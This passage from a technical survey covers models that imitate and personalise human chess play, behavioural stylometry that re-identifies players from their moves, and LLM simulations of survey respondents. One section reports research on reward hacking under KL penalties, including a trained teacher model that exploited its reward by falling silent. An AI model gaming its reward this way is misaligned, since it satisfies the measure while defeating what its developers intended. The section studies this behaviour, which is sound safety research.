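The two versions with search predicted human moves equally well and searched the same amount on average, but one performed 210 points better than the other against 2500-rated players. Prediction accuracy is evidently a poor guide to playing strength, because a few critical positions decide many games but make up a small share of the test.

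The experiment tested Allie's strength, but it could not show whether anyone would mistake Allie for a person, because the players knew they were facing a program. Some players praised its humanlike mistakes, while others complained of blunders late in the game.

In October 2026, Marcus compared three models, grading each out of 100 on several abilities. He also found that the model that predicted moves best was not the one that best matched players' strength.

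| Model | Predicting human moves | Matching strength |
|---|---|---|
| Allie 2.0 | 99 | 48 |
| Chessbook-1 | 96 | 81 |
| Maia-3 | 85 | 56 |

According to Marcus, Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, and Allie 2.0's strength drifts at both ends of the rating scale. He built Chessbook-1 specifically to play at the right strength, so its lead there deserves more caution than the near-tie in predicting moves. His grades also can't be compared with the rating-point errors that Zhang and colleagues measured for the original Allie.

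### Close to the imitator, far from the person

These programs do only a modest amount of search, and their value estimates come largely from human games. A more powerful optimiser could satisfy the same KL penalty and still behave in ways no person would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* because developers of language models use the same penalty. The developers first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original predictor. They hope the penalty will prevent extreme behaviour when the reward does not quite capture what they want.

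The weakness is that the penalty measures distance from the imitator, which only approximates the people. Suppose people never take some action but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. This error adds little to the behavioural cloning loss, and plain sampling would produce the action only once in a thousand decisions. But if the action's estimated value is 1 higher than that of every alternative and λ is 0.1, the exponential formula multiplies its weight by e^10, about 22,000, and the program takes it 96% of the time.

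Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator has such openings. Their imitator assigns a weight to every computable explanation of the human record, with more weight on simpler ones. One explanation is that people always behave as they have so far, and another is that they do so only until some event, then pursue the reward by any means. Both fit the record perfectly because the event has not happened yet. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second explanation is only slightly more complicated than the first, so the imitator has to give it some weight.

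An optimiser can wait for the event and then act on that explanation with only a limited increase in KL divergence. The bound on this increase depends on how complicated the reward and the event are, and not directly on the amount of training data. As the data grows, it does come to include the simplest events that were previously unprecedented, but extraordinarily slowly.

To look for the effect in practice, the researchers used Mixtral, an open language model, to play both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and capped its total KL divergence from the original model over each conversation. With the looser cap of 20 units, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With a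 cap of 10, the teacher also moved toward saying nothing, with moderate success. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the silent teacher's in 89% of comparisons.

A cap of 10 allows the teacher to behave in a way the original model would in roughly one of 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you." Most of the divergence occurs at the start, because after a few silences the original model also predicts more silence. Longer conversations therefore did not weaken the effect, even though their average divergence per word was lower.

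The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimiser exploiting a simple behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out, but the theorem concerns an ideal reasoner that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems they tested were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Chess programs are also less exposed to this failure because winning is the actual goal, so too much optimisation makes their play less human without making them pursue the wrong goal.

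As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and the optimiser would incur an infinite penalty for taking it. As long as the true model of the person is in the set, the optimiser is at least as close to the person as it is to this imitator.

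The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks a human for help. It asks less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator. They suggested that a collection of separately trained networks might approximate it, but they hesitated to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the networks might overlook the same possibility.

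## Fitting a model to one person

Researchers tell apart two players with the same rating by adjusting a population model to one player's games. Some methods retrain the whole network for each person. Others leave the network as it is and learn a few dozen numbers per person, which takes far fewer games.

### Retraining the whole network

In a 2022 paper, Kleinberg and Anderson took the Maia network for players rated in the 1900s and trained it further on the games of 400 Lichess players, producing a separate model for each. Each player had at least 20,000 games and an average rating between 1000 and 2000. The personal models matched their player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best of the nine Maia networks. The researchers had expected little improvement because they thought the differences between individuals would be too faint.

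Retraining worked best when every layer of the network could change. Starting from random weights worked much worse, so the personal models still relied on what Maia had learned from other people. Starting from a different one of the nine Maia networks made little difference, even if that network's rating band was far from the target player's rating.

Because the personal models could have gained their advantage by memorising each player's favourite openings, the test skipped the first ten moves, as in the earlier work on Maia. By the fifteenth move of each side, only 0.02% of test positions had appeared in the training games, and the personal models were still ahead. They did just as well on games from December 2020, all played after the training games.

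The benefit depended heavily on how much the person had played. Kleinberg and Anderson added groups of 40 players with shorter records to see how short a record had to be for the benefit to disappear.

| Games played by the target | Nearest Maia network | Personal model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
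| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

The researchers suspect the models of players with 1,000 games were *overfitted*. A network with millions of adjustable weights can reduce its loss on a small set of games by memorising coincidences. Suppose a player moved a knight to the edge of the board in two training positions, for a different reason each time. The network may learn to predict that move in any position that looks similar. Its loss on the training games keeps falling while its predictions for new games get worse, because training also overwrites weights that had worked well for people in general.

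The training schedule made this more likely. It ran for 30,000 steps, or about 7.5 million positions. A thousand games contain roughly 40,000 positions where it is the target player's turn, so the model would see each one nearly 200 times. With 40,000 games, it would see each one about five times.

Few people have played enough games for this method. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical person would need about 1,000 hours to play 5,000 games, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

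### Sharing the adjustments between players

A person's games go further if they have less to determine. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, froze a Maia-like network and gave it a set of small adjustments that all players share. Each adjustment is a *low-rank adapter*, which changes a weight matrix W to

W + A·Bᵀ

where A and B are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W. The network has 32 adapters at each of 24 places, and every player has a list of 256 numbers that determines how to mix them. Two players who handle some kind of position alike can use the same adapter for it, so each benefits from the other's games.

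Omi and colleagues trained the adapters on 244 million games by 47,864 players. To model a new player, they kept the adapters fixed and learned only the 256 numbers from 100 of that player's games. The individual models' accuracy ranged from 45% to 69%, so some players are much more predictable than others.

### Starting from similar players

Tang and colleagues reduced the requirement to about 20 games with a method called Maia4All. Maia-2, the model it builds on, has a vector of 128 numbers for each of 11 rating bands. Maia4All instead gives each person a *player vector* of the same length.

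The first step, called enrichment, uses *prototypes*, the 100 most active players in each band (1,100 in all). Each prototype's vector starts as a copy of its band's vector. Training on the prototypes' games then changes both the vectors and the rest of the network. Enrichment trains Maia-2, which previously distinguished only 11 levels of strength, to respond to differences between 1,100 people.

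The second step finds prototypes who resemble the new player. A separate network uses the player's moves to estimate the probability that each prototype made them. The new player's starting vector is a weighted average of the vectors of the best matches. Choosing from a fixed list of people is easier than predicting moves, so even a few games can give a useful starting point.

In the last step, the program freezes the shared weights φ and adjusts only the new player's vector e to minimise

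L(e) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ; φ, e)

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, computed only on that person's moves.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on 110 non-prototype players, ten from each band. The table also includes versions that leave out part of the method.

| Model | About 20 games | About 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, using only the player's rating | 51.46% | 51.46% |
| Maia-2 with a tuned player vector, no enrichment | 51.89% | 51.95% |
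| Enriched model, vector started from the rating | 52.49% | 53.08% |
| Enriched model, vector started from prototypes | 53.22% | 53.65% |
| The same, with the shared weights also tuned | 52.97% | 53.95% |

Without enrichment, tuning a vector hardly helps, even with 500 games. Matching a player to prototypes also does little by itself. With 20 games, the matched vector was 51.7% accurate before any tuning, barely better than plain Maia-2. Tuning it on the same games added 1.5 percentage points.

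Freezing the shared weights helps when there is little data because it limits what the model can learn from it. Twenty games supply only about 800 positions, which is little evidence for changing millions of weights. A player vector can only select among ways of playing that the network already represents, so the model can memorise little about particular positions. With 500 games, this limit does more harm than good, and tuning all the weights is 0.3 points better.

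The 1.8-point gain from 20 games is as large as the one Kleinberg and Anderson got from 5,000. But a vector stops improving early. Going from 20 games to 500 added only 0.4 points, whereas retraining the whole network kept producing gains up to 40,000 games. Maia4All also needs a large group of other people with long records, which many fields outside chess lack.

### Vectors for champions

Sogliuzzo and colleagues applied player vectors to 16 famous 20th-century players, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. They made a copy of Maia-2's vector for players rated above 2000 for each player, then tuned it on that player's games while keeping the rest of the network frozen. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. The model of Alekhine gained 1.4 points, while the models of Capablanca, Korchnoi and Larsen became slightly less accurate.

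These champions left plenty of games, so a shortage of data is probably not the main reason. The researchers skipped enrichment and gained half a point, about what Tang and colleagues gained without it. Maia-2 has a single vector for all players rated above 2000, so it had never learned to tell very strong players apart.

Adding a tree search of 100 simulations cut accuracy to 26.3%, a far larger drop than Jacob and colleagues saw with any of their settings. Sogliuzzo and colleagues kept the search because it improved a separate measure of style.

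### Correcting the scores of candidate moves

A still smaller change leaves the population model intact and corrects its output. Carlson built this into Matilda, his program that combines Maia-3 with Stockfish. Its adjusting network can also take a vector u of 32 numbers for the player. If z_a is Maia-3's score for move a, the corrected score is

z′_a = z_a + δ_a(s, E, u)

where s is the position and E contains the engine's evaluations. The correction δ is zero for any move outside the 16 that Maia-3 proposes. Suppose Maia-3 scores three moves at 2, 1 and 0, and a player's corrections are −0.5, +0.5 and 0. The scores become 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

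Before training, every correction is zero, so Matilda's predictions are identical to Maia-3's. Carlson first trained the adjusting network without player vectors, then froze it and trained the vectors. In a tenth of the training examples, he replaced the player's vector with a generic one. The same network can therefore predict each move with and without information about the player, which makes the comparison fair.

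Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, used a simpler correction that shows how a vector can represent taste. One network describes each candidate move with a list of 32 numbers, f_a, and the player has a list u of the same length:

δ_a = σ·√32·cos(f_a, u)

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It therefore raises the scores of the kinds of moves the player favours and lowers the scores of those the player avoids, by at most σ·√32. All players share the same σ, which is learned during training.

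Carlson's corrections need little data. He fitted vectors to players whose games were not used in training. A vector fitted to a player's first 10 moves gave a loss 0.79% higher than the generic vector's. With about 60 moves, or two games, the two losses were equal, and with 500 moves the fitted vector's loss was 0.94% lower. Matching the generic vector is a much smaller achievement than the 1.8-point gain in accuracy that Tang and colleagues got from 20 games.

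### Separating style from strength

A player vector may improve predictions just by recording that someone is stronger or weaker than the model assumed. Carlson tried to avoid this by building on a model that already receives the player's rating, so that the vector would capture other differences between players. He then tested how well a linear regression could recover a player's average rating from the vector's 32 numbers. The regression explained 12% of the variation in rating among players rated 1000 to 2500 and 16% among those above 2500, but none when the ratings were randomly shuffled.

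Carlson attributes the higher figure to Maia-3's unreliable response to ratings above 2600, which leaves the vector as the model's only reliable way to represent differences in strength. A linear regression can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, so the vectors may contain more information about strength than these figures suggest.

Starting from similar players makes it harder to separate style from skill. When Carlson started each new vector from the average vector of players with similar ratings, predictions improved by 0.81% before he had used any of the person's moves. But the regression then explained 48% of the variation in rating. This doesn't matter if the goal is only prediction, but it does if the vector is supposed to describe a player's style.

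### Why grandmasters were hard to model

Kleinberg and Anderson also tried their method on grandmasters, but did not get the same gains. They suggested that the strongest players choose nearly optimal moves so often that models built on Maia struggle to predict them better than an ordinary chess engine does. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that earlier research found higher-rated players behave more alike, so a personal model has less to learn.

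*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) returned to full retraining in October 2026 with 14 elite players, starting from a network trained on games by players rated 2200 or more. Accuracy rose for 13 of the players, and the average gain across all 14 was 1.2 points. The table shows six of the players.

| Player | Training games | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura | 19,997 | 54.0% | 57.2% |
| Vincent Keymer | 10,906 | 53.8% | 56.7% |
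| Anatoly Karpov | 3,128 | 51.9% | 54.3% |
| Magnus Carlsen | 17,561 | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Alireza Firouzja | 19,999 | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Bobby Fischer | 660 | 57.2% | 56.7% |

Badanin writes that the models "mostly failed" and blames a lack of data. A lack of data may well explain Fischer's result, but not Firouzja's, since Kleinberg and Anderson gained about 4 points for amateurs with 20,000 games. Nakamura's model improved the most, which may be partly because Badanin chose the training settings using Nakamura's games.

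For the ten current players, Badanin compared the retrained networks, one per player, with a single model that takes instructions in words, such as "play like Magnus Carlsen". The single model did nearly as well, with a slightly lower loss but fewer matched moves, 54.6% against 55.5%.

Hanna tested player vectors and candidate corrections on eight elite grandmasters, using a base model trained on none of their games. With either method, each player's own vector predicted that player better than any of the other seven did, so the models had learned something specific to each person. The average gains were small. In relative terms, player vectors raised the probability of the move played by about 0.7%, and candidate corrections by about 0.9%. Roughly a third of the gain from player vectors was not specific to the player, because another grandmaster's vector also beat the generic model.

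Matilda's predictions of elite players improved far more, but mainly because of the engine. For players rated above 3000, across blitz and rapid games, Maia-3 matched 61.1% of moves. Matilda without player vectors matched 68.2%, and adding them raised this only to 68.4%. This fits Kleinberg and Anderson's suggestion about near-optimal moves: the earlier models mostly lacked a way to calculate, and more information about the person could not make up for that.

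Carlsen is a partial exception. On 373 of his moves, a version of Matilda without engine evaluations had a loss 6.2% higher than Maia-3's. The full program's loss was 6.2% lower than Maia-3's without his vector and 9.6% lower with it. Carlson examined five other grandmasters in the same way. Using their own vectors made predictions slightly better for three of them and slightly worse for the other two, so Carlsen's result may be weak evidence about grandmasters in general.

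### What personal data add to a rating

In the invented position, half of the weak players capture with the queen and fall into the trap. A personal model might assign the capture an 80% probability for a player who regularly takes material this way and 20% for one who seldom does. The model can learn this habit from similar positions, so neither player needs to have faced this exact one.

Kleinberg and Anderson found that the personal models predicted moves of every quality better than Maia did, including serious blunders, although good moves were easier to predict than bad ones. The more the two models differed in the probability they gave to the move a person played, the more likely it was that the personal model's was higher. A blunder that the personal model predicts and Maia does not is probably a weakness particular to that player, which could make it useful in lessons. Such habits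 are also distinctive enough to identify the player.

The personal models also gave higher probabilities, on average, to the moves players made. Kleinberg and Anderson report average perplexities of 1.95 for the personal models and 2.15 for Maia. These cannot be perplexities in the usual sense, because the corresponding figure for openings is 0.92 and a perplexity cannot be below 1. If they are losses measured in bits, the perplexities are about 3.9 and 4.4, close to what others have measured for Maia-2 and Maia.

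Among players rated above 2500, Carlson found that the player vector reduced the prediction loss by 1.35% in the first few moves of the game and by much less afterwards. It helped most with castling and quiet pawn moves, and hardly at all with checks. It reduced the loss by 0.6% when players had more than a minute on the clock, but increased it by 0.3% when they had less than ten seconds. Strong players seem to show their preferences mainly when several moves are reasonable and they have time to choose.

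The vectors seldom changed Matilda's top prediction, so they improved the loss more than the accuracy. In Kleinberg and Anderson's study, by contrast, accuracy rose throughout the game. They studied weaker players, had thousands of games from each, and adjusted a whole network, so their models could learn habits that 32 numbers may be too few to represent.

Personal data also seem to improve predictions more for weaker players. Carlson's vectors reduced the loss by 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250, but by only 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with about 2,500 games per person. Enriched models whose vectors started from the player's rating gained 2.2 points over Maia-2 for players rated below 2000 and 1.1 points for those above. Carlson attributes the pattern to weaker players considering a wider range of moves reasonable, which leaves more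 room for individuals to differ.

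## Testing whether the model has captured the person

Training a model on one player's games can make it more accurate without teaching it anything specific to that player. The games may be more recent than the ones used to train the population model, or played at a higher level, and a model that learns either difference will also predict many other people better. Carlson plotted the player vectors of six well-known grandmasters and found them in the same region, but spread out within it. This is consistent with the vectors reflecting both habits that strong players share and habits particular to each player.

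### Other people's models as a control

The obvious check is to have models trained on other people predict the target person's decisions too. *Mixture of Masters* includes this test for ten grandmasters. The researchers trained a copy of the same small chess language model on each player's games, then measured how often every copy matched each player's moves in games left out of training.

| Player predicted | Before personal training | Player's own model | Average of the other nine models |
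|---|---|---|---|
| Anish Giri | 44.6% | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Magnus Carlsen | 47.2% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| Alireza Firouzja | 49.0% | 49.0% | 48.6% |
| Maxime Vachier-Lagrave | 46.2% | 46.5% | 46.6% |
| Average of all ten | 46.3% | 48.3% | 46.6% |

Training a model on a player's games improved its predictions of that player by 2 points on average. Other players' models improved about a sixth as much on the same games. Vachier-Lagrave's model improved by 0.3 points, but the other players' models improved slightly more on his games, so the gain isn't evidence that his model learned anything about him. Firouzja's model did not improve, but it still predicted him better than the other players' models did.

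Probabilities gave a clearer result than accuracy. In nine of the ten cases, the player's own model gave the moves played a higher probability than the other models did. Its advantage was largest in the opening but continued into the endgame.

Hanna's comparison of eight grandmasters' vectors was the same kind of test, but Hanna had also used the test games to decide when to stop training, so the games were not fully independent of the training process.

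### Identifying people from their moves

With enough models, the wrong-person test can also identify people. The researcher runs every model on an unknown player's games and names the person whose model matches the most moves. Identifying people from their decisions alone is called *behavioural stylometry*.

Kleinberg and Anderson tried this with their individual models of 400 amateurs. The table shows how often this identified the right person. A *ply* is one player's move, so 30 plies are 15 moves by each side.

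| Games by the unknown player | All moves | Only moves after ply 10 | Only moves after ply 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Guessing at random would succeed 0.25% of the time. A classifier given only how much each move had worsened the player's position reached 1.4% at best, so the models were not identifying players just by how well they played. The personal models also predicted other players' moves less accurately than Maia did, which suggests that much of what they had learned applied only to their own player.

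The researchers then repeated the test using only blunders, and accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.9%. That is two or three more people identified out of 400, too few to show that mistakes are more revealing than other moves. But mistakes alone were enough to identify almost everyone. The researchers counted about 35% of all moves as blunders, which is surprisingly high for errors that lower the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

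### How much the openings give away

In the table, accuracy falls steeply when the early moves are missing. Many players repeat a few openings from memory, so a model can identify players by those openings without learning how they decide in new positions.

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measured this with a simple baseline that needs no neural network. The baseline records five consecutive moves from each game, averages the records over 100 games, and names the known player with the closest average. Given the opening moves of the same 400 players, it was right 99% of the time, slightly more often than the personal models. With only moves from the 15th onward, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 55% for the personal models.

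The researchers also built a network specifically to identify people. It turns each game into a vector y of 512 numbers, and the average over a player's games, c, represents that player. Training minimises

L(y) = −S_own + log Σₖ exp(Sₖ), where Sₖ = w·cos(y, cₖ) + b

Here w and b are learned numbers, and the sum runs over all the players in a training batch. The loss is cross-entropy over players instead of moves. It pulls each game towards the average of the same player's other games and away from the other players' averages. To identify someone, the program compares the average of 100 unattributed games with the average of 100 known games from each candidate. It can add new candidates without further training.

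| Candidates | Moves used | Openings baseline | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,844 amateurs | All | 93% | 98% |
| 2,844 amateurs | From move 15 | 24% | 86% |
| 41,184 amateurs | From move 15 | 8% | 54% |
| 2,157 top-ranked players | All | 65% | 55% |
| 2,157 top-ranked players | From move 15 | 4% | 31% |

The network does not need differences in strength to tell players apart. Among 522 players with ratings in the 1900s, it identified 92.5% from their later moves. Top-ranked players were much harder to tell apart, partly because the network had trained only on amateurs. When given whole games, the simple baseline identified top-ranked players more often than the network did.

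The opening shapes the position for a long time, so leaving out the first 14 moves does not remove all trace of it. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network only on moves from the 15th onward, it identified 39% of 232 players. The main network, whose training included openings, identified 99% of them from the same late moves. The researchers also split individual players' games as White into those that began with the king's pawn and those that began with the queen's pawn. The network's averages for the two groups were as far apart as those for different people. Much of what the network uses to identify players is therefore the kind of game they like to play.

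This network cannot predict moves, so its success shows that people can be told apart, but not that a predictive model has captured them. The vectors of Omi and colleagues can be used both to predict moves and to identify players. To identify a player, the program fits a new vector to the unattributed games and finds the most similar stored vector. With 100 games, it identified 99.8% of the same 400 players and 94.4% of players in a pool of 47,864. For players whose games were not used to train the shared network, accuracy was 87.6% among 10,000 candidates. In Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football, the method identified 86.7% of players among 2,000 candidates, so it does not need memorised chess openings.

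Omi and colleagues also split each of 50 chess players' records into 50 parts and fitted a vector to every part. Vectors from the same person were far more alike than vectors from different people. This suggests the vectors capture something stable, although the researchers acknowledge that a person's style may change with the opponent, the opening or the stage of the game.

Tang and colleagues needed the least data. Maia4All identified players among 1,100 candidates with 89% accuracy from about 20 games each, excluding each side's first five moves. The separate network that matches new players to prototypes made these identifications. The players in the test were the prototypes it had learned to recognise, so the result doesn't show how well the method would identify newcomers.

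### How many moves are enough

An individual model is typically only about 5 percentage points more accurate on its own player than on others. Kleinberg and Anderson used a simplified calculation to show why such a small margin can identify someone. They assumed that there are n models and that all predictions are independent. Each model matches a stranger's move with probability p, which is at least ½, and its own player's move with probability p(1 + ε).

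After m moves, the right model should have about pm(1 + ε) matches and each wrong model about pm. The midpoint is pm(1 + ε/2). If the right model finishes above the midpoint and every wrong model finishes below it, the right model has the most matches.

*Chernoff bounds* limit the probability that a sum of independent random events ends up far from its average. For small ε, they show that any one model finishes on the wrong side of the line with a probability of at most e^(−ε²m/24). The probability that at least one of the n models does so is therefore at most n·e^(−ε²m/24). To keep this below a chosen failure rate δ, it is enough to have

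m > (24/ε²)(ln n + ln(1/δ))

Accuracies of 50% on strangers and 55% on the model's own player give ε = 0.1, and a 90% chance of success means δ = 0.1. For 400 players, the formula then gives 2,400 × (5.99 + 2.30), or about 19,900 moves, roughly 500 games. The paper prints ln(100) where δ = 0.1 gives ln(10). With ln(100), the answer would be about 25,400 moves, which contradicts the paper's statement that fewer than 20,000 are enough.

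In practice, 100 games were enough for 95% accuracy even without the first ten plies of each game, which left about 3,500 moves. The formula uses a Chernoff bound, which guarantees a sufficient number of moves but tends to overestimate how many are needed. Under the same assumptions, a normal approximation gives only about 2,400 moves.

The models also make predictions for the same moves. They all tend to get an obvious recapture right and a strange move wrong, and such moves do not affect which model scores higher. Suppose the right model alone is correct on 12.5% of moves, a given wrong model alone is correct on 7.5%, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. The right model still leads by 5 points, but fewer than 1,000 moves would then be enough.

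Assuming the same margin for everybody can also make the task look easier than it is. After ply 30, 100 games still contain roughly 2,500 moves, but identification from those moves succeeded only 55% of the time. The margin is probably smaller late in the game, and some pairs of players are more alike than average.

The formula also helps explain why similar players are a bigger obstacle than large pools of candidates. Going from 400 candidates to 40,000 raises the required number of moves by only 56%, because n appears inside a logarithm, while halving the margin quadruples the required number. The grandmaster models in *Mixture of Masters* had an average margin of 1.7 points. For the same number of candidates, that would require about eight times as many moves as a margin of 5 points.

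### Comparing habits instead of single moves

A model can match many of a person's moves and still misrepresent that person's habits. Suppose a player castles kingside in 70% of similar positions and queenside in the other 30%. A model that always castles kingside matches more moves than one that copies these frequencies, but only the second castles on each side about as often as the player does.

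Sogliuzzo and colleagues therefore compared distributions of moves. They described each move by the board before and after it, using 2,304 numbers, then compressed the description to a point on a flat map. A 15 × 15 grid divides the map into cells, and the share of moves in each cell gives a distribution. They compared two such distributions, P and Q, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

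With logarithms to base 2, this is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the castling example, it is 0.17 for the model that always chooses the king's side and 0 for the model that copies the frequencies.

The measure could tell the 16 champions apart. The divergence between two sets of games by the same champion was at most 0.069, while the divergence between different champions was at least 0.101. It was often lower between players from similar eras, so the measure also reflects the playing styles of a period.

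| Compared with the champion's training games | Average divergence | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other games by the same champion | 0.046 | – |
| Maia-2 | 0.159 | 45.0% |
| Maia-2 with a player vector | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| Maia-2 with a player vector and search | 0.101 | 26.3% |

Search made the models much worse at predicting moves but brought their distributions closer to the champions'. This closer match probably doesn't mean that they represent the champions better. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search and compression may simply smooth the distributions, making them look more alike. The two versions without search always played their most probable move, so some of their divergence may have the same cause as in the castling example. Sampling their moves would have tested this.

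The best average divergence, 0.101, is no smaller than the divergence between the two most similar champions. The researchers also compared each model only with its own target, not with other champions, so the lower divergence could mean that search makes the models resemble champions in general.

### Making the models play each other

If two models have captured two people, games between the models should resemble games between the people. Hanna tested this with Amadeus, using the same eight elite players, who form 28 pairs. Hanna excluded the 1,609 real games between them, from 25 to 131 per pair, from all training, and fitted the individual models only to the players' games against opponents outside the group.

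For each pair, the program played 10,000 games with generic models of both players, 10,000 with personal models of both, and 10,000 with each player personalised alone. The generic models already took the players' ratings into account. Hanna compared the simulated games with the real ones using the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. If one player won 30%, drew 50% and lost 20% of the real games, and the simulation gave 40%, 40% and 20%, the distance would be 0.1.

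| Method of personalisation | Results, generic models | Results, personal models | Openings, generic models | Openings, personal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player vectors | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.554 | 0.537 |
| Candidate corrections | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.555 | 0.437 |
| Both combined | 0.163 | 0.152 | 0.554 | 0.444 |

Player vectors brought the results closer to the real ones for 22 of the 28 pairs. Candidate corrections did not improve the results, but they improved the choice of openings for 27 pairs. Hanna combined the two methods only after seeing how each had done separately, so that test is more exploratory.

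Hanna then applied a wrong-person control to the whole group by assigning the eight learned identities to the eight players in all 40,320 possible ways. With candidate corrections, the correct assignment matched the real openings better than any other, but it ranked only 8,096th for results. With player vectors, the correct assignment ranked 143rd for results and 1,789th for openings, so the vectors also contained some information about who was playing.

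The models learned each player's opening repertoire from games against outsiders, and the test shows that much of it carries over to new opponents, but not that the middlegames were similar. Small samples account for part of the improvement in openings. Hanna drew sets of simulated games as small as the real sets and compared them with the full simulation they came from. The average distance for openings was 0.38 with generic models and 0.32 with candidate corrections, although the two sets differed only by chance. About half of the improvement of 0.118 may therefore arise because the personal models' openings are easier to estimate from a few games.

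All the observed distances were larger than sampling alone would produce, so the models still missed something. They could not resign or agree to a draw, which real grandmasters often do. Hanna also used Stockfish to discourage weak moves during the simulations, and found in earlier tests that this reduced the differences between players. Some of the remaining gap may come from how two particular players behave against each other, for example if one avoids a favourite opening against the other. A model trained only on games against other opponents could not learn this, but the experiment cannot separate such effects from ordinary errors in the individual models.

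## Predicting individuals outside games

Outside games, people rarely leave as many comparable decisions on record as chess players do. This is a bigger obstacle to prediction than the fact that there is often no agreed best answer, because behavioural cloning needs only a record of what people did.

Researchers therefore work with past actions, answers from interviews and surveys, or written text. For interviews, surveys and text, they usually start from a large language model, which has learned from many other people's writing. They put the information about a person into the prompt and tell the model to answer as that person would, using the same model weights for everyone. Many researchers call the result a *digital twin*.

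### Simulating 1,052 people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their life story, work, health, money and politics, and asked its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and living conditions, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with someone else. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

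The researchers gave a language model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict the person's answers from the first session. They began with GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, whose results are in the table. The model never saw the answer it had to predict. The researchers dropped 27 GSS questions that the interview had asked in nearly the same words, which left 150.

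| Basis of the prediction | GSS answers matched | Correlation on personality traits | Average error in economic games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | – | 0.39 |
| The sample's most common answer or average | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
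| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Given only demographics (age, gender, race and political views), the model predicted GSS answers hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. The interview raised accuracy by 9 points, and the interview and survey answers together raised it by 12. Interviews were more useful for predicting facts about people's lives, and survey answers for predicting most attitudes.

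In a check on 200 participants, about 10% of the GSS questions had explicit answers in the transcript and another 31% had implied answers, so the model had little to work out on those questions. For instance, a participant who has been on disability for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. On the remaining questions, the model still did 5 points better with the interview than with demographics. Much of the transcript was also redundant. When the researchers removed a random 80% of it, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

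In the economic games, however, no description of the person predicted choices better than the sample average did. No transcript included a statement of how the person would play, and only 5.5% of cases offered any basis for inferring it. People's accounts of themselves seem to reveal little about how they divide real money. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people actually do.

The researchers also trained models on other participants' answers to the same questions. Decision trees that used demographics and survey answers matched 72.6% of GSS answers, about as many as the prompted model, which had no such training. Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, matched 75.2% after training with interviews and survey answers, but 62.2% after training with demographics.

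### What "86% of self-consistency" means

People do not always agree with themselves. The participants repeated only 79.5% of their GSS answers after two weeks, so Park and colleagues also calculated a normalised score:

normalised accuracy = model's agreement with the person / person's agreement with their own later answers

Normalised accuracy is the share of a person's answers that a model matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. GPT-4o, given both the interview and the survey answers, matched 68.3% of answers, while people repeated 79.5% of their own, which gives the widely quoted normalised accuracy of 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the score to 92%.

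Dividing accuracy by self-agreement makes weak predictors look good. Always guessing the most common answer scores 75% (59.3/79.5) without using any information about the individual. The completeness formula of Fudenberg and colleagues avoids this by counting only the improvement over a simple baseline. With the most common answer as the baseline and self-agreement as the target, GPT-4o covered 45% of the gap (9.0 of 20.2 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 covered 67%.

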